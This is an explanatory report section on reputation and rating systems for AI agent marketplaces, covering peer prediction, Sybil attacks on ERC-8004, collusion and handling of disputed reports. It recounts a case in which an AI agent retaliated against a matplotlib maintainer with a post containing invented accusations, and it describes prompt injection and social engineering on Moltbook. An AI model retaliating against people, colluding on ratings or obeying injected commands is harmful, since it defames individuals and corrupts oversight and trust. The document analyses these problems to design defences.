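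The simulated groups developed echo chambers, and opinions sometimes froze. Enßlin and colleagues attribute this to the agents' limited memory, which holds only a compressed summary of what they have heard. A full log avoids the problem until it is too long to read and someone has to summarise it. The game fixes in advance how often each agent lies, so it can show how lies spread but not whether an agent would choose to lie.

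### Hiding ratings until both parties have submitted

The simplest protection against retaliation is to keep both ratings secret until both parties have submitted them or a deadline has passed. The translator then has to rate the client without seeing the client's complaint, so in the earlier example an honest complaint no longer costs the client $4.

On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other in public, so whoever rated second could repay a good rating or retaliate for a bad one. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) used laboratory markets to compare ways of preventing this, including hidden ratings and an additional rating that only buyers could give. Such changes led to more accurate ratings, more trust and more efficient trade. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, which keeps sellers from retaliating but also from using ratings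 to warn others about bad buyers.

Hidden ratings have some weaknesses. A translator that knows it left out two clauses can anticipate a complaint and give the client a bad rating preemptively. It can also retaliate later, in a report on another job or outside the system. Two agents that agreed beforehand to praise each other can still do so. And since an agent can no longer give a good rating first in the hope of getting one back, it may not bother to rate at all.

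Open registers have no operator to hold ratings until both agents have submitted them. Instead, each agent can publish a coded version that commits it to a rating, then reveal the rating later. But an agent that dislikes the other's rating may refuse to reveal its own. Requiring a deposit that an agent loses if it refuses would discourage this.

### Separate reputations for acting and reporting

An agent's skill at a task such as translation may not show how truthfully it reports on other agents. *What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* (2023) tested whether readers of gossip should keep separate reputations for the two. It simulated 200 agents that met at random for 10,000 rounds and told each other about recent partners. In some populations all gossip was true, and in others agents always reported that the partner had defected. Readers guessed whether the gossiper was honest or malicious,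 and the simulation varied how often they guessed correctly.

With one reputation, a reader that thinks a gossiper is malicious becomes less willing to cooperate with it. With separate reputations, the reader gives the gossiper's reports less weight but treats it the same as a partner. Cooperation started at about 50% and developed as follows:

| Gossip | Readers' guesses about motive | One reputation | Separate reputations |
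|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | Mostly right | Rises to 100% | Stays near 50% |
| Always true | Mostly wrong | Collapses | Stays near 50% |
| Always "defected" | Always right | Collapses | Stays near 50% |
| Always "defected" | Always wrong | About 35% | Collapses |

The rise to 100% is weak evidence for using one reputation, because the agents reached it by rewarding one another for honest gossip whether or not they had cooperated. In a real market, a careless translator could then win jobs by writing honest reviews. Separate reputations are safer because cooperation collapses only if readers fail to recognise malicious gossip. The model sets the share of correct guesses without explaining how readers would make them. It also gives every agent in a population the same gossiping habit, whereas a real log would mix honest and malicious reports.

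A platform can look for a motive to lie in facts it already has, such as whether the client sells translations itself, and can compare reports with audits. In the simulation, a report moves the reader's opinion by 0.5 times the witness's reporting reputation, so a witness at 0.9 shifts it by 0.45 and one at 0.2 shifts it by 0.1. Newcomers need some starting value. A patient liar can also build up credibility with accurate reports on small jobs and then use it against one important rival.

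If audits are too expensive, the platform might instead measure a witness's reliability by how often it agrees with other witnesses. This can penalize the most useful witnesses. The client that reported the missing clauses disagrees with three witnesses who praised the agent, so its reporting reputation would fall even though it told the truth.

### Paying witnesses by peer prediction

Peer prediction is meant to reward honesty without an audit or punishing a truthful minority. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser set out the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). The platform turns each witness's report into a forecast of what another witness will report, and pays the first witness more when the forecast is more accurate.

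Suppose half of all translators are careful and always deliver complete contracts. The other half are careless and do so 60% of the time. Two clients, Ann and Ben, hire the same translator for separate jobs, and Ann finds clauses missing. She now knows the translator is careless, so Ben's contract has a 60% chance of being complete. If the platform paid Ann $1 whenever her report matched Ben's, and Ben was honest, she would expect $0.60 from lying and $0.40 from telling the truth.

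Under peer prediction, the platform works out the same probabilities. If Ann reports missing clauses, it forecasts a 60% chance that Ben will report a complete contract. If she reports a complete one, the translator is more likely to be careful and the forecast rises to 85%. The platform pays Ann 1 − (x − p)² dollars, where p is the forecast and x is 1 if Ben reports a complete contract and 0 if he reports missing clauses. This gives the following payments:

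| | Ben reports "complete" | Ben reports "missing" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann reports "complete" | $0.98 | $0.28 |
| Ann reports "missing" | $0.84 | $0.64 |

Ann expects 0.6 × $0.84 + 0.4 × $0.64 = $0.76 if she tells the truth and 0.6 × $0.98 + 0.4 × $0.28 = $0.70 if she lies. If her contract had been complete, she would expect about $0.87 for the truth and $0.81 for a lie. Honesty pays about six cents more in either case, as long as Ben is honest too. This gives Ann a strict incentive to be honest, whereas witnesses in the equilibrium of Zhu and colleagues are indifferent. The platform can strengthen the incentive by raising all the payments.

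Larger incentives quickly become expensive. A competitor that gains $1.20 by disparaging the translator would need payments 19 times as large to report honestly, or about $16 for a report on a $40 translation. The platform could recover the money by charging every witness a fixed fee, but honest witnesses would then sometimes lose money and might prefer not to report.

The method also gives clients little reason to check the file carefully. A client that never opens it and always reports "complete" earns about $0.84 on average, while one that checks and reports honestly earns $0.85. If checking costs more than about a cent, a selfish client will skip it.

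Two clients that always report "complete" get $0.98 each, more than they would earn by reporting honestly. If one client does this, the other earns the most by doing the same, so peer prediction can reward the exchange of empty praise it is meant to prevent. Agents that run on the same model might settle on such a pattern without communicating. They might also overlook the same missing clauses and still collect the higher payment for agreeing. Pairing witnesses at random from different models and operators makes both problems less likely.

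The platform also has to know the figures its forecasts rely on, such as the share of careful translators, and the witnesses have to accept them. A marketplace with years of audited jobs can estimate these figures, but a new one cannot. The figures also change whenever operators replace the models their translators run on.

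## Defending ratings against fake identities and collusion

Peer prediction, audits and separate reporting scores all assume that each witness is a different party. If one operator controls all three accounts that praise the translator, their reports agree perfectly, and a platform that pays for agreement pays that operator three times. New accounts cost almost nothing on an open register, so ratings there show what happens when nobody checks who controls the accounts.

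### What ERC-8004 records and who may write to it

Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,300 ratings. Most agents were little more than reserved names. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

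The standard has three registers. The identity register gives each agent a number, an owner and a link to its description. The reputation register stores ratings. The validation register would hold independent checks of an agent's work, but it was not yet running on these blockchains.

A rating consists of a number and two free-form labels, such as "uptime" or "quality". It may link to a file with more detail, including a proof of payment, but the register doesn't check the file. Any account can rate an agent, except the accounts of its owner and authorised operators. The rule blocks only those accounts, so an owner can send a few cents to a new account and rate the agent from there.

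To get a score, a reader chooses a list of reviewers and the register averages their ratings. The specification warns that an average over all reviewers is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, so a careful reader would include only reviewers it has reason to trust. According to Xiong and colleagues, no system for identifying such reviewers exists yet.

### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues argue that a reader can rely on a score in the presence of cheats only if it meets four conditions:

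- All the ratings in the average measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few dishonest ratings can't move the score very far.
- Each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
- Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain.

ERC-8004's average fails all four. Reviewers use the same field for marks out of 100, marks out of 5, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Averaging only the ratings that share a label doesn't solve this. Ethereum ratings labelled "review" have a median of 4 and a mean of about 37, apparently because some reviewers mark out of 5 and others out of 100.

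The field also accepts enormous positive and negative numbers. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one new rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to 0. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but most agents have so few ratings that their averages would still be easy to raise. On each blockchain, the median agent needs only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

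The table gives the study's main figures on evidence, cost and fake reviewers:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
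| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Proof is optional, so an honest client may leave a rating without it. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment used by x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web services in digital dollars. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may have used free services or paid in another way, but there is little sign that most reviewers were anyone's customers.

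On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70 in total, or 259 times the cost of a rating. An attacker might gain much less than the agent earned, so this ratio somewhat overstates the incentive to fake ratings. But a rating costs only about a quarter of a cent, so even a tiny gain would cover it.

### Does a shared funder prove a shared controller?

A new blockchain account usually needs coins for fees before it can do anything. Xiong and colleagues looked up which account first sent coins to each reviewer. They then grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same account, directly or through another reviewer, and linked groups across blockchains.

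This is a reasonable way to find suspects, but a shared funder doesn't prove a shared controller. Many people get their first coins from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one ordinary account. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts as funders but describe no such exclusion for exchanges. A platform that covers its users' first fees would create the same pattern. One platform on Base handled identities in bulk, registering 6,975 agents and transferring 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

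On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the few ratings with a payment proof, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared proof is uninformative, since anyone can fill in the field. Yet 669 of the 770 ratings with a proof cite codes that match real payments, nearly all of them into one marketplace's shared escrow account. The funding trail looks the same whether these reviewers were paying their own agents or were genuine customers whose accounts the marketplace had funded.

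The reviewers' behavior is more convincing evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 made no further transactions. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. These accounts wrote about three-quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain, so the high share of flagged ratings there depends little on how well the method works for other reviewers.

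Some of these groups may not have been trying to deceive anyone. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. A company that automatically tested agents from many accounts would also look like a Sybil group, and its ratings would still mislead a reader that took those accounts for independent customers.

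The method can also miss fakes, because a careful attacker can fund each account from a different source. Xiong and colleagues don't report how often it misses fake reviewers or flags genuine ones. Their figures are best read as the percentage of reviewers who share a source of funds, and the true percentage of fake reviewers could be higher or lower. Testing the method on accounts with known owners would help estimate its error rates.

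### Why a better average is not enough

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme ratings. Suppose a translator has twenty honest ratings of 95, and clients hire only translators who score at least 90. A competitor then opens new accounts and rates the translator 0 from each.

Suppose an agent has twenty ratings of 95 and then receives some zeros. If its score is the mean, the first zero lowers it to 1,900/21, or 90.5, and the second to 1,900/22, or 86.4. If its score is the median, it stays at 95 through nineteen zeros. The twentieth lowers it to 47.5, halfway between 0 and 95.

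| Score | Zeros needed | Cost on Base | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | $0.005 | $0.11 |
| Median | 20 | $0.054 | $1.10 |

Using the median makes the attack ten times as expensive, but on Base it still costs only about five cents, plus a little to set up the accounts. In the earlier example, a competitor gained $1.20 on average when the translator lost its next job. Both attacks would therefore be profitable on Base, and even on Ethereum, an attack on the median would roughly pay for itself.

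Scoring agents by their median rating instead of their mean can make self-promotion easier. Suppose a poor translator has twenty honest ratings of 60 and wants a score of 90. It needs 60 fake ratings of 100 to raise the mean that far, but only 21 to raise the median. The median takes fewer because the fakes only have to outnumber the honest ratings, however far those are below 90.

Better averaging changes how many fake ratings an attacker needs, but the attack stays cheap as long as ratings are cheap to submit. If each rating cost $1, the competitor would have to spend $20 to submit twenty ratings of zero, and would have no reason to do so for a gain of $1.20.

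### ALIGN's two colluding attackers

Zhu and colleagues tested collusion in ALIGN by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the regular agents cross-checking public reports, giving less weight to invented criticism and refusing to help the attackers after repeated defections.

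This test is much milder than the conditions on an open register. The two attackers could not create new identities, so they could not outnumber the honest witnesses or return under new names. On Base, twenty extra ratings cost about five cents. The result also compares the attackers' earnings with their victims' earnings, so it doesn't show how much the victims lost. A harder test would let each attacker open ten accounts and replace any that got a bad record.

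### Making fake ratings expensive

One option is to accept a rating only from an account that has already paid the agent. The register would look up the payment on the blockchain and check the payer, the recipient and the date, instead of relying on a link in a file. The competitor would then have to buy twenty translations at $40 each to give the translator twenty zeros, and all $800 would go to the translator.

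Proof of payment is far less effective against self-praise, because the money comes back. A translator that owns 21 fake clients can pay itself $40 from each and lose only the fees. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts the average fee for such a payment at $0.017, so 21 fake purchases and ratings would cost about $0.41. A 5% marketplace commission on each job would raise the cost to more than $42.

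Payments can also be hard to match to agents. Several agents may share one wallet, and an escrow account pools money for many sellers before paying it out, often to addresses that don't appear in the register. A marketplace that issued its own receipts could avoid this, but readers would have to trust the marketplace.

A cap per controller limits how much one party can influence a score, however many accounts it has. If the competitor's twenty zeros count as one, the translator's mean stays above the threshold, at 90.5. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping reviewers by source of funds or verified identity.

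Grouping reviewers by the source of their funds can make an attack easier. Suppose fifteen of the translator's twenty honest clients got their first coins from the same exchange. If they count as one reviewer, only six honest votes remain and a single zero lowers the mean to 81, so the competitor needs fewer zeros than it did without the cap. Verified identities would be more accurate, but somebody has to issue them, and a register that required them would no longer be open to everyone.

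A simpler defense is to limit how often one account can rate the same agent. On Base, one reviewer had rated a single agent 1,181 times. A limit would stop that, but an attacker could open more accounts.

A stake is a deposit that a reviewer loses if its rating turns out to be false. With a $5 deposit per rating, twenty ratings of zero would tie up $100. A 10% chance of losing it all would make the expected loss $10, well above the competitor's gain of $1.20. But someone has to judge disputes, and many honest clients would rather say nothing than risk $5 to publish a complaint they might not be able to prove.

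A stake can be computing work instead of money. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of AI models that answer questions and rank one another's answers. A new member must pass test tasks in the subjects it claims to know before it can take part in the ranking, so each additional identity requires more computing. Passing the tests shows that a member is capable, but an operator with one good model can still enter it under many names if the influence is worth the computing bill.

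### Weighting ratings by the reputation of the rater

A reputation system can limit the harm from fake reviewers by giving their ratings little weight. Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina developed this idea for file-sharing networks in *EigenTrust* (2003), which weights each rating by the rater's own reputation. That reputation depends in turn on the ratings the rater has received, so a program starts with rough scores and recalculates them until they stop changing. It also gives some fixed weight to a few members trusted from the start. Fakes that praise one another therefore gain little unless reputable members also rate them well.

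Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman showed in 2005 why a trusted starting point is important. If a method looks only at the pattern of ratings and treats all accounts alike, an attacker can copy the whole network with fake accounts and put its own account in the position of the most reputable member. The copy has the same pattern as the original, so the method has to give both the same scores. Cheng and Friedman concluded that no useful method of this kind can resist fake accounts, known as Sybil identities. A method that traces trust outward from a particular reader can resist them, because the fake network reaches that reader only through whatever trust honest members have placed in the attacker.

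*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes AgentRank-UC, which adapts PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages. Each agent reports how often it called other agents and how well those calls went. AgentRank-UC calculates one ranking from usage and another from results, then multiplies them with adjustable weights. A popular but incompetent agent therefore scores lower than it would on popularity alone.

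In their simulation, a small group of mediocre agents called one another often to appear popular. The table shows the share of the total score that went to this group across three types of task:

| Ranking | Share held by the colluders |
|---|---|
| Usage only | 14–17% |
| AgentRank-UC | 11–12% |
| Results only | 8–9% |

AgentRank-UC did better than ranking by usage alone but worse than ranking by results alone, because the colluders could inflate only their usage. They couldn't fake results, which the simulation drew from each agent's real competence. In a real market, a fake client could report that every job was perfect. To prevent this, Krishnamachari and Rajesh propose signed reports, random audits of 1 to 5% of the records and limited influence for new identities, but the simulation didn't test these measures against false reports.

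They also prove an upper limit on the colluders' share of the usage ranking, but it is very high. With a common PageRank setting, in which 85% of the weight follows actual calls, ten colluders among 100 agents could hold up to 86.5%. The limit rises as the colluders add accounts, because each account receives a small amount of weight when it joins.

### Letting ratings flow only through a buyer's own network

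Anduin, developed by Ramji and colleagues at the payments company Circle, traces trust outward through payments between agents and doesn't use ratings. Ramji and colleagues consider voluntary ratings too rare. They say that ERC-8004 has fewer than 4,000, but that is true only of Ethereum, not of the three blockchains together.

Anduin recommends new providers to a buyer as follows:

1. It starts with the providers that the buyer has already paid.
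2. It finds other buyers that have paid the same providers.
3. It lists the providers those buyers have paid and the first buyer has not.
4. It treats each payment total as the width of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from the buyer to each provider on the list.

Suppose the purchasing agent has paid a proofreader $4. Buyer X has paid $8 each to the same proofreader and a translator, and buyer Y has paid $1 to each. In the basic version, the translator scores 4 because the first pipe, the purchasing agent's $4 payment, is the narrowest. Several providers often tie in the basic version because they all reach the limit set by the purchasing agent's payments. To address this, an amplified version multiplies the width of the first pipe by the number of buyers that connect it to the translator. X and Y double the width to 8, so the translator scores 8.

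Suppose a dishonest translator wants to outrank this one. It can create a thousand fake buyers that pay it large sums, and it loses only fees because it keeps the money. But those payments don't count until the fake buyers also pay the proofreader, and the dishonest translator doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that, however many identities it creates, its score can't exceed the amount it spends at providers the purchasing agent already uses, so it has to spend more than $8 at those providers to beat a score of 8.

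Ramji and colleagues tested Anduin on x402 payments. Their full dataset has 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. They took a 90-day period and checked whether each method's first recommendation was the new provider that a buyer actually paid next. They then calculated the minimum cost of putting a fake provider at the top of the list for all 813 buyers in the test, or among the top ten:

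| Ranking method | First recommendation correct | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers a provider has | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Number of buyers that share a provider with this buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Anduin, amplified version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Anduin was about as accurate as counting shared buyers, but faking first place cost 23 times as much under Anduin. Counting all of a provider's buyers made first place extremely expensive to fake, but only because the most popular provider had an enormous lead.

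The $8,259 is about 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the 90 days. Whether that deters an attacker depends on how much the attacker expects to earn. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, but reaching first place on its list cost only $291. A dishonest provider that expected to make more than $291 from this buyer would find the attack worthwhile. The provider also receives services for the money it spends at other providers, which it may be able to use or resell.

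The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. The median payment is one cent, so a patient attacker could break this assumption by first selling the buyer something cheap and satisfactory through a provider it controls. Its fake buyers could then pay that provider, and the money would return to the attacker.

A payment also doesn't show that the buyer was satisfied. In 51% of buyer–provider pairs, the buyer had paid only once, and Anduin can't distinguish satisfied buyers from those who left after being cheated. Repeat business is probably a better sign. When Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which a buyer had paid a provider instead of the amount paid, the share of correct first recommendations rose to 25.5%. Faking such a record takes time as well as fees, so they could not put a price on it and left this version out of the attack tests.

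The accuracy test also covered an unusual group. In the 30 days after the 90-day period, only 813 of its 136,646 buyers tried an established provider they had never paid before. Anduin gives no recommendations to a buyer that has not paid anyone, and it gives a new provider no score until another buyer in the network has paid it.

### Starting again under a fresh name

A system that gives every new name a good reputation lets cheats escape their records, which is a reason to treat newcomers as Anduin does, even if it may seem unfair. In the earlier donation game with simple standing, an agent that refused to help a recipient in good standing saved 1 but lost help worth 4.95. If the agent can change its name without penalty and start again with a good reputation, it saves 1 and loses nothing. A selfish agent would refuse every time and change its name after each refusal.

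Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that a community can sustain cooperation if newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have built up a record. They also found that no other arrangement does substantially better when anyone can freely take a new name. Honest newcomers are treated worse too, because nobody can tell them from cheats who have come back under new names.

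In the donation game, donors can deter name changes by refusing only some newcomers. If they refuse a share p, an agent that changes its name loses p × 4.95 on average. When p is at least 20.2%, this loss outweighs the 1 the agent saves by changing names. At 20.2%, an honest newcomer loses, on average, help worth about 1 on its first turn as recipient. The donor saves about 0.2, so the group loses about 0.8 per newcomer. The assessment rule must also let donors keep their good reputation when they refuse a newcomer. Otherwise, they will help every newcomer.

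An entry fee can have the same effect without wasting help. An agent that saves 1 by refusing to help has no reason to change its name if a new one costs at least 1.01 in the next round. Friedman and Resnick also proposed a trusted intermediary that would give each person a single, permanent pseudonym without revealing who is behind it. For AI agents, the intermediary would probably have to identify operators, since one operator can run any number of agents.

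AgentRank-UC combines elements of both approaches. New identities start with little influence over other agents' rankings and gain more over time, or sooner if they put down a deposit. But every new agent gets some visibility from the start so clients can find it. Someone who opens a hundred accounts gets that visibility a hundred times, unless the marketplace reserves it for verified operators.

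The translator saves $4 whenever it skips the thorough check, so a new name should cost it at least $4. The marketplace could charge this as a fee or require it as a discount on the first job. An honest translator would pay it once, while one that abandoned its name after every careless job would pay it each time.

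## Handling messages that persist, including public attacks

If getting a new name is hard enough, an agent will keep its current one, along with every report about its conduct. Some of those reports will be mistaken or malicious, and others will describe faults that the operator has since fixed.

### How an old message keeps acting

An old message affects agents because software keeps showing it to them. For example, Zhu and colleagues had ALIGN's agents reread the whole log on every turn.

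Suppose a recipient in round 3 wrongly reports that D refused to help. D's donor in round 4 reads the report and refuses to help D. The donor notes in its private memory that D is unreliable, and D truthfully reports the donor's refusal. The mistake now affects D's record, the donor's memory and the donor's record, so deleting the round 3 entry would undo only part of the damage.

Agents can also repeat a claim until it looks like several independent reports. Suppose the translation agent has eight favorable reports, which give it a score of 90% under the rule of succession. A client then falsely writes that the translator passed a contract to a competitor, and the score falls to 82%. Three other agents read this, decide not to hire the translator and post their own warnings. If the scoring program counts these warnings as new evidence, the score falls to 64%, although none of the three ever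 dealt with the translator.

Recording what a witness saw and what it read in separate fields would prevent this. If each second-hand entry also cites the report it relies on, the program can find the three warnings and stop showing them once the client admits the mistake.

### What a permanent mark costs

Suppose 2% of reports are wrong and a single bad report marks an agent permanently. An agent that always cooperates then has a 64% chance of being falsely marked within 50 reports (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). After 200 reports the chance is 98%, so a mark by then mostly shows that an agent has been active for a long time.

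A more lenient rule marks an agent only while at least three of its last ten reports are bad. For an agent that always cooperates, the chance of no false reports in ten is 81.7%, of one 16.7%, and of two 1.5%, so the chance that it is marked at any given moment is about 0.09%. The chance that it is ever marked over 50 reports is about 1%, and the mark disappears as the false reports drop out of the last ten.

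These figures assume that errors are independent. But a regular client whose model can't read the translator's file format may send three false complaints in a row.

Leniency also benefits real defectors. If all reports were accurate, an agent could refuse two recipients in every ten forever and never get a mark. With b = 5 and c = 1, it would save 2 for every ten recipients, and the two it refused would lose 10 in total.

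Errors make this riskier, because an agent that has refused twice needs only one false report to reach three. At a 2% error rate, an agent that refuses twice in every ten turns is marked about 14% of the time. If donors refuse marked agents, it loses help worth about 7 and saves 2. Refusing once in every ten turns is safer, because the agent is then marked 1.3% of the time, losing about 0.6 and saving 1.

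The table uses γ = 0.99 and compares these rules with one based only on the latest report. Simple standing works roughly this way when all recipients are in good standing.

| When donors refuse an agent | An agent that always cooperates | An agent that refuses once in ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| After any bad report, forever | 64% chance of a mark within 50 reports | Saves 1, then loses all later help |
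| If its latest report is bad | Marked 2% of the time | Saves 1, loses about 4.8 |
| If three of its last ten reports are bad | Marked 0.09% of the time | Saves 1, loses about 0.6 |

Looking only at the latest report deters occasional cheating much better than the three-in-ten rule. But an honest agent loses help worth about 1 over ten turns as recipient, compared with almost nothing under the three-in-ten rule. A marketplace could use the stricter rule for ordinary faults and keep a longer record of rare, serious faults that someone has verified, such as leaking a contract.

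### The matplotlib case

The best-documented public attack by an AI agent targeted a human, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted code to make part of the library faster, and Shambaugh rejected it. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of Shambaugh's posts about the case, explains that matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution.

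There were other reasons to reject the change. Shambaugh had written up the task to give beginners an easy way into the project, and the write-up took longer than the change itself would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making.

The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that named Shambaugh in the title. It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information. It attributed the rejection to prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including that "Blog posts create permanent documentation of bad behavior." It later published an apology but left the attack online.

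Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked to its attack post rather than to Shambaugh's account or the full discussion. The estimate is one person's impression, but it suggests that readers judged the dispute by whichever version they saw first.

The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the case with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, including a warning that inaccurate content could become part of "a persistent public record." It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

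The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and, in an account reproduced on The Shamblog, described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer, and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator told it to find and fix bugs, blog often and handle replies itself, sending messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, but kept the agent running for six days afterwards.

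Each OpenClaw agent has a "soul" file that describes its personality and that it can edit. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. The operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

It is still unclear how much the operator steered the attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published it without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an agent. According to a later post that the AI Incident Database reprints, the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This shows that software was running the account, but the operator could have sent it instructions at any time. Only the agent's full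 logs could settle this, and the operator has not published them.

### Expiry, correction, reply, withdrawal and appeal

The agent's apology did not fix the attack because readers could still find the attack without the apology. A reputation log can do better if its designer decides in advance how to handle disputed reports. For example, the client that complained about clauses 14 and 15 might find them in an appendix it had not opened.

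The simplest protection against a mistaken report is to let it expire, which works even if the client never notices its mistake. But a cheat can wait if reports expire after 90 days, or do ten tiny jobs well if they expire after ten more jobs. A rule that requires both the wait and the jobs, and gives larger jobs more weight, is harder to exploit.

If the client does notice, it should be able to correct its report. The log should show the new version by default and notify agents that read the old one, because some will have copied the claim into their private memories.

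The translator should also have a right of reply, in case the client refuses to correct the report. It could write that the clauses are on page 58 and link to the delivered file. The reply should appear beside the complaint, given how readers of the attack on Shambaugh responded when they saw only one account. Like any self-report, the reply should not affect the score.

Withdrawal is harder to get right because the translator could pay clients to withdraw accurate complaints. If a complaint would lose it a $12 job, it could pay the client up to $12 to withdraw it. If the log deletes withdrawn complaints, nobody will notice that the translator has persuaded fifteen clients to withdraw theirs. Keeping each complaint in the log, marked as withdrawn and with the reason, leaves the pattern visible without counting the complaints in the score.

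Withdrawing a text without a clear explanation can also mislead readers. When Ars Technica removed its article because it "did not meet our standards", some readers thought the story itself was in doubt. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and give a specific reason for the retraction. Shambaugh also asked GitHub, where the agent had submitted its code, to keep the agent's account as a record.

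Some material needs deleting, such as passwords, private addresses and threats. A designer who wants to be able to delete it should keep the text of reports off permanent ledgers like the one behind ERC-8004.

The remaining option is to let agents appeal to a person. Suppose a marketplace receives 500 justified complaints and 200 false ones a day. If appeals are free, all 700 agents may appeal, and at ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 117 hours a day. A $5 fee, refunded to agents that win, would reduce this load by discouraging guilty agents from appealing. If reviewers decide correctly nine times in ten and a complaint that stands costs an agent $12, an innocent agent gains $10.30 on average by appealing, while a guilty one loses $3.30.

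An appeal also needs someone with the authority to decide it. A marketplace can appoint a reviewer, but no central authority governs the agents in what Reid and colleagues call open environments. Shambaugh could only publish a rebuttal and ask the operator and GitHub for help.

### Evidence, not instructions

A language model receives reports through the same channel as its instructions, so someone can hide a command in a report. This technique is called prompt injection. If the report is in a persistent log, the command can reach every later reader.

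Such attacks have already happened on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites an assessment that flagged 506 of them in the site's first 72 hours. Some could make an agent upvote posts or follow accounts, which would corrupt the site's reputation signals. Agents may also store a hidden command and act on it later, when it is harder to trace. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people had bypassed the site's agent verification to run campaigns of this kind.

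An operator can tell an agent not to obey other agents' posts. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes that rule in a sample configuration for a cautious agent. But the rule is only text, which the model has to weigh against other text. A safer design uses a separate reader that can't spend money, hire or post. The reader turns each report into a fixed form that lists who bought what, what was missing and what supports the claim, and the purchasing agent sees only the form. An attacker can still get a false claim onto the form, but can't write directly to the purchasing agent.

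Much manipulation contains no commands, so filtering out commands is not enough. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) classified 31.9% of attacks on Moltbook as social engineering and only 3.7% as prompt injection. An agent should therefore check who wrote each report, what the writer saw, and whether anything else supports it.

### How agents criticise one another on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. Unlike in the donation game, agents there don't need a good record to get help. But the site offers evidence of what agents write about one another when no experimenter has asked them to gossip.

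AI agents gossip less than people do. In *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) compared Moltbook with PTT, a large Taiwanese discussion site for humans, and found gossip in 2.5% of Moltbook posts (5.8% excluding automated posts) and 35.4% of PTT posts. About 65% of the gossip on Moltbook was about other agents and 22% about the writer's own operator. Agents cited a quotation, log or other document for 37% of their judgements of one another and gave no source for a third.

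The replies matter more for a reputation system. Other participants challenged the original judgement in 21% of the agents' threads and 65% of the human ones. When an early reply agreed with the judgement, nobody later disputed it in 84% of agent threads and 45% of human ones. Language models labelled the data, and the size of the gap depends on how Hua and colleagues correct for the models' errors, but the gap remained under every correction they tried. Several agreeing replies from agents are therefore poor evidence that a claim is true.

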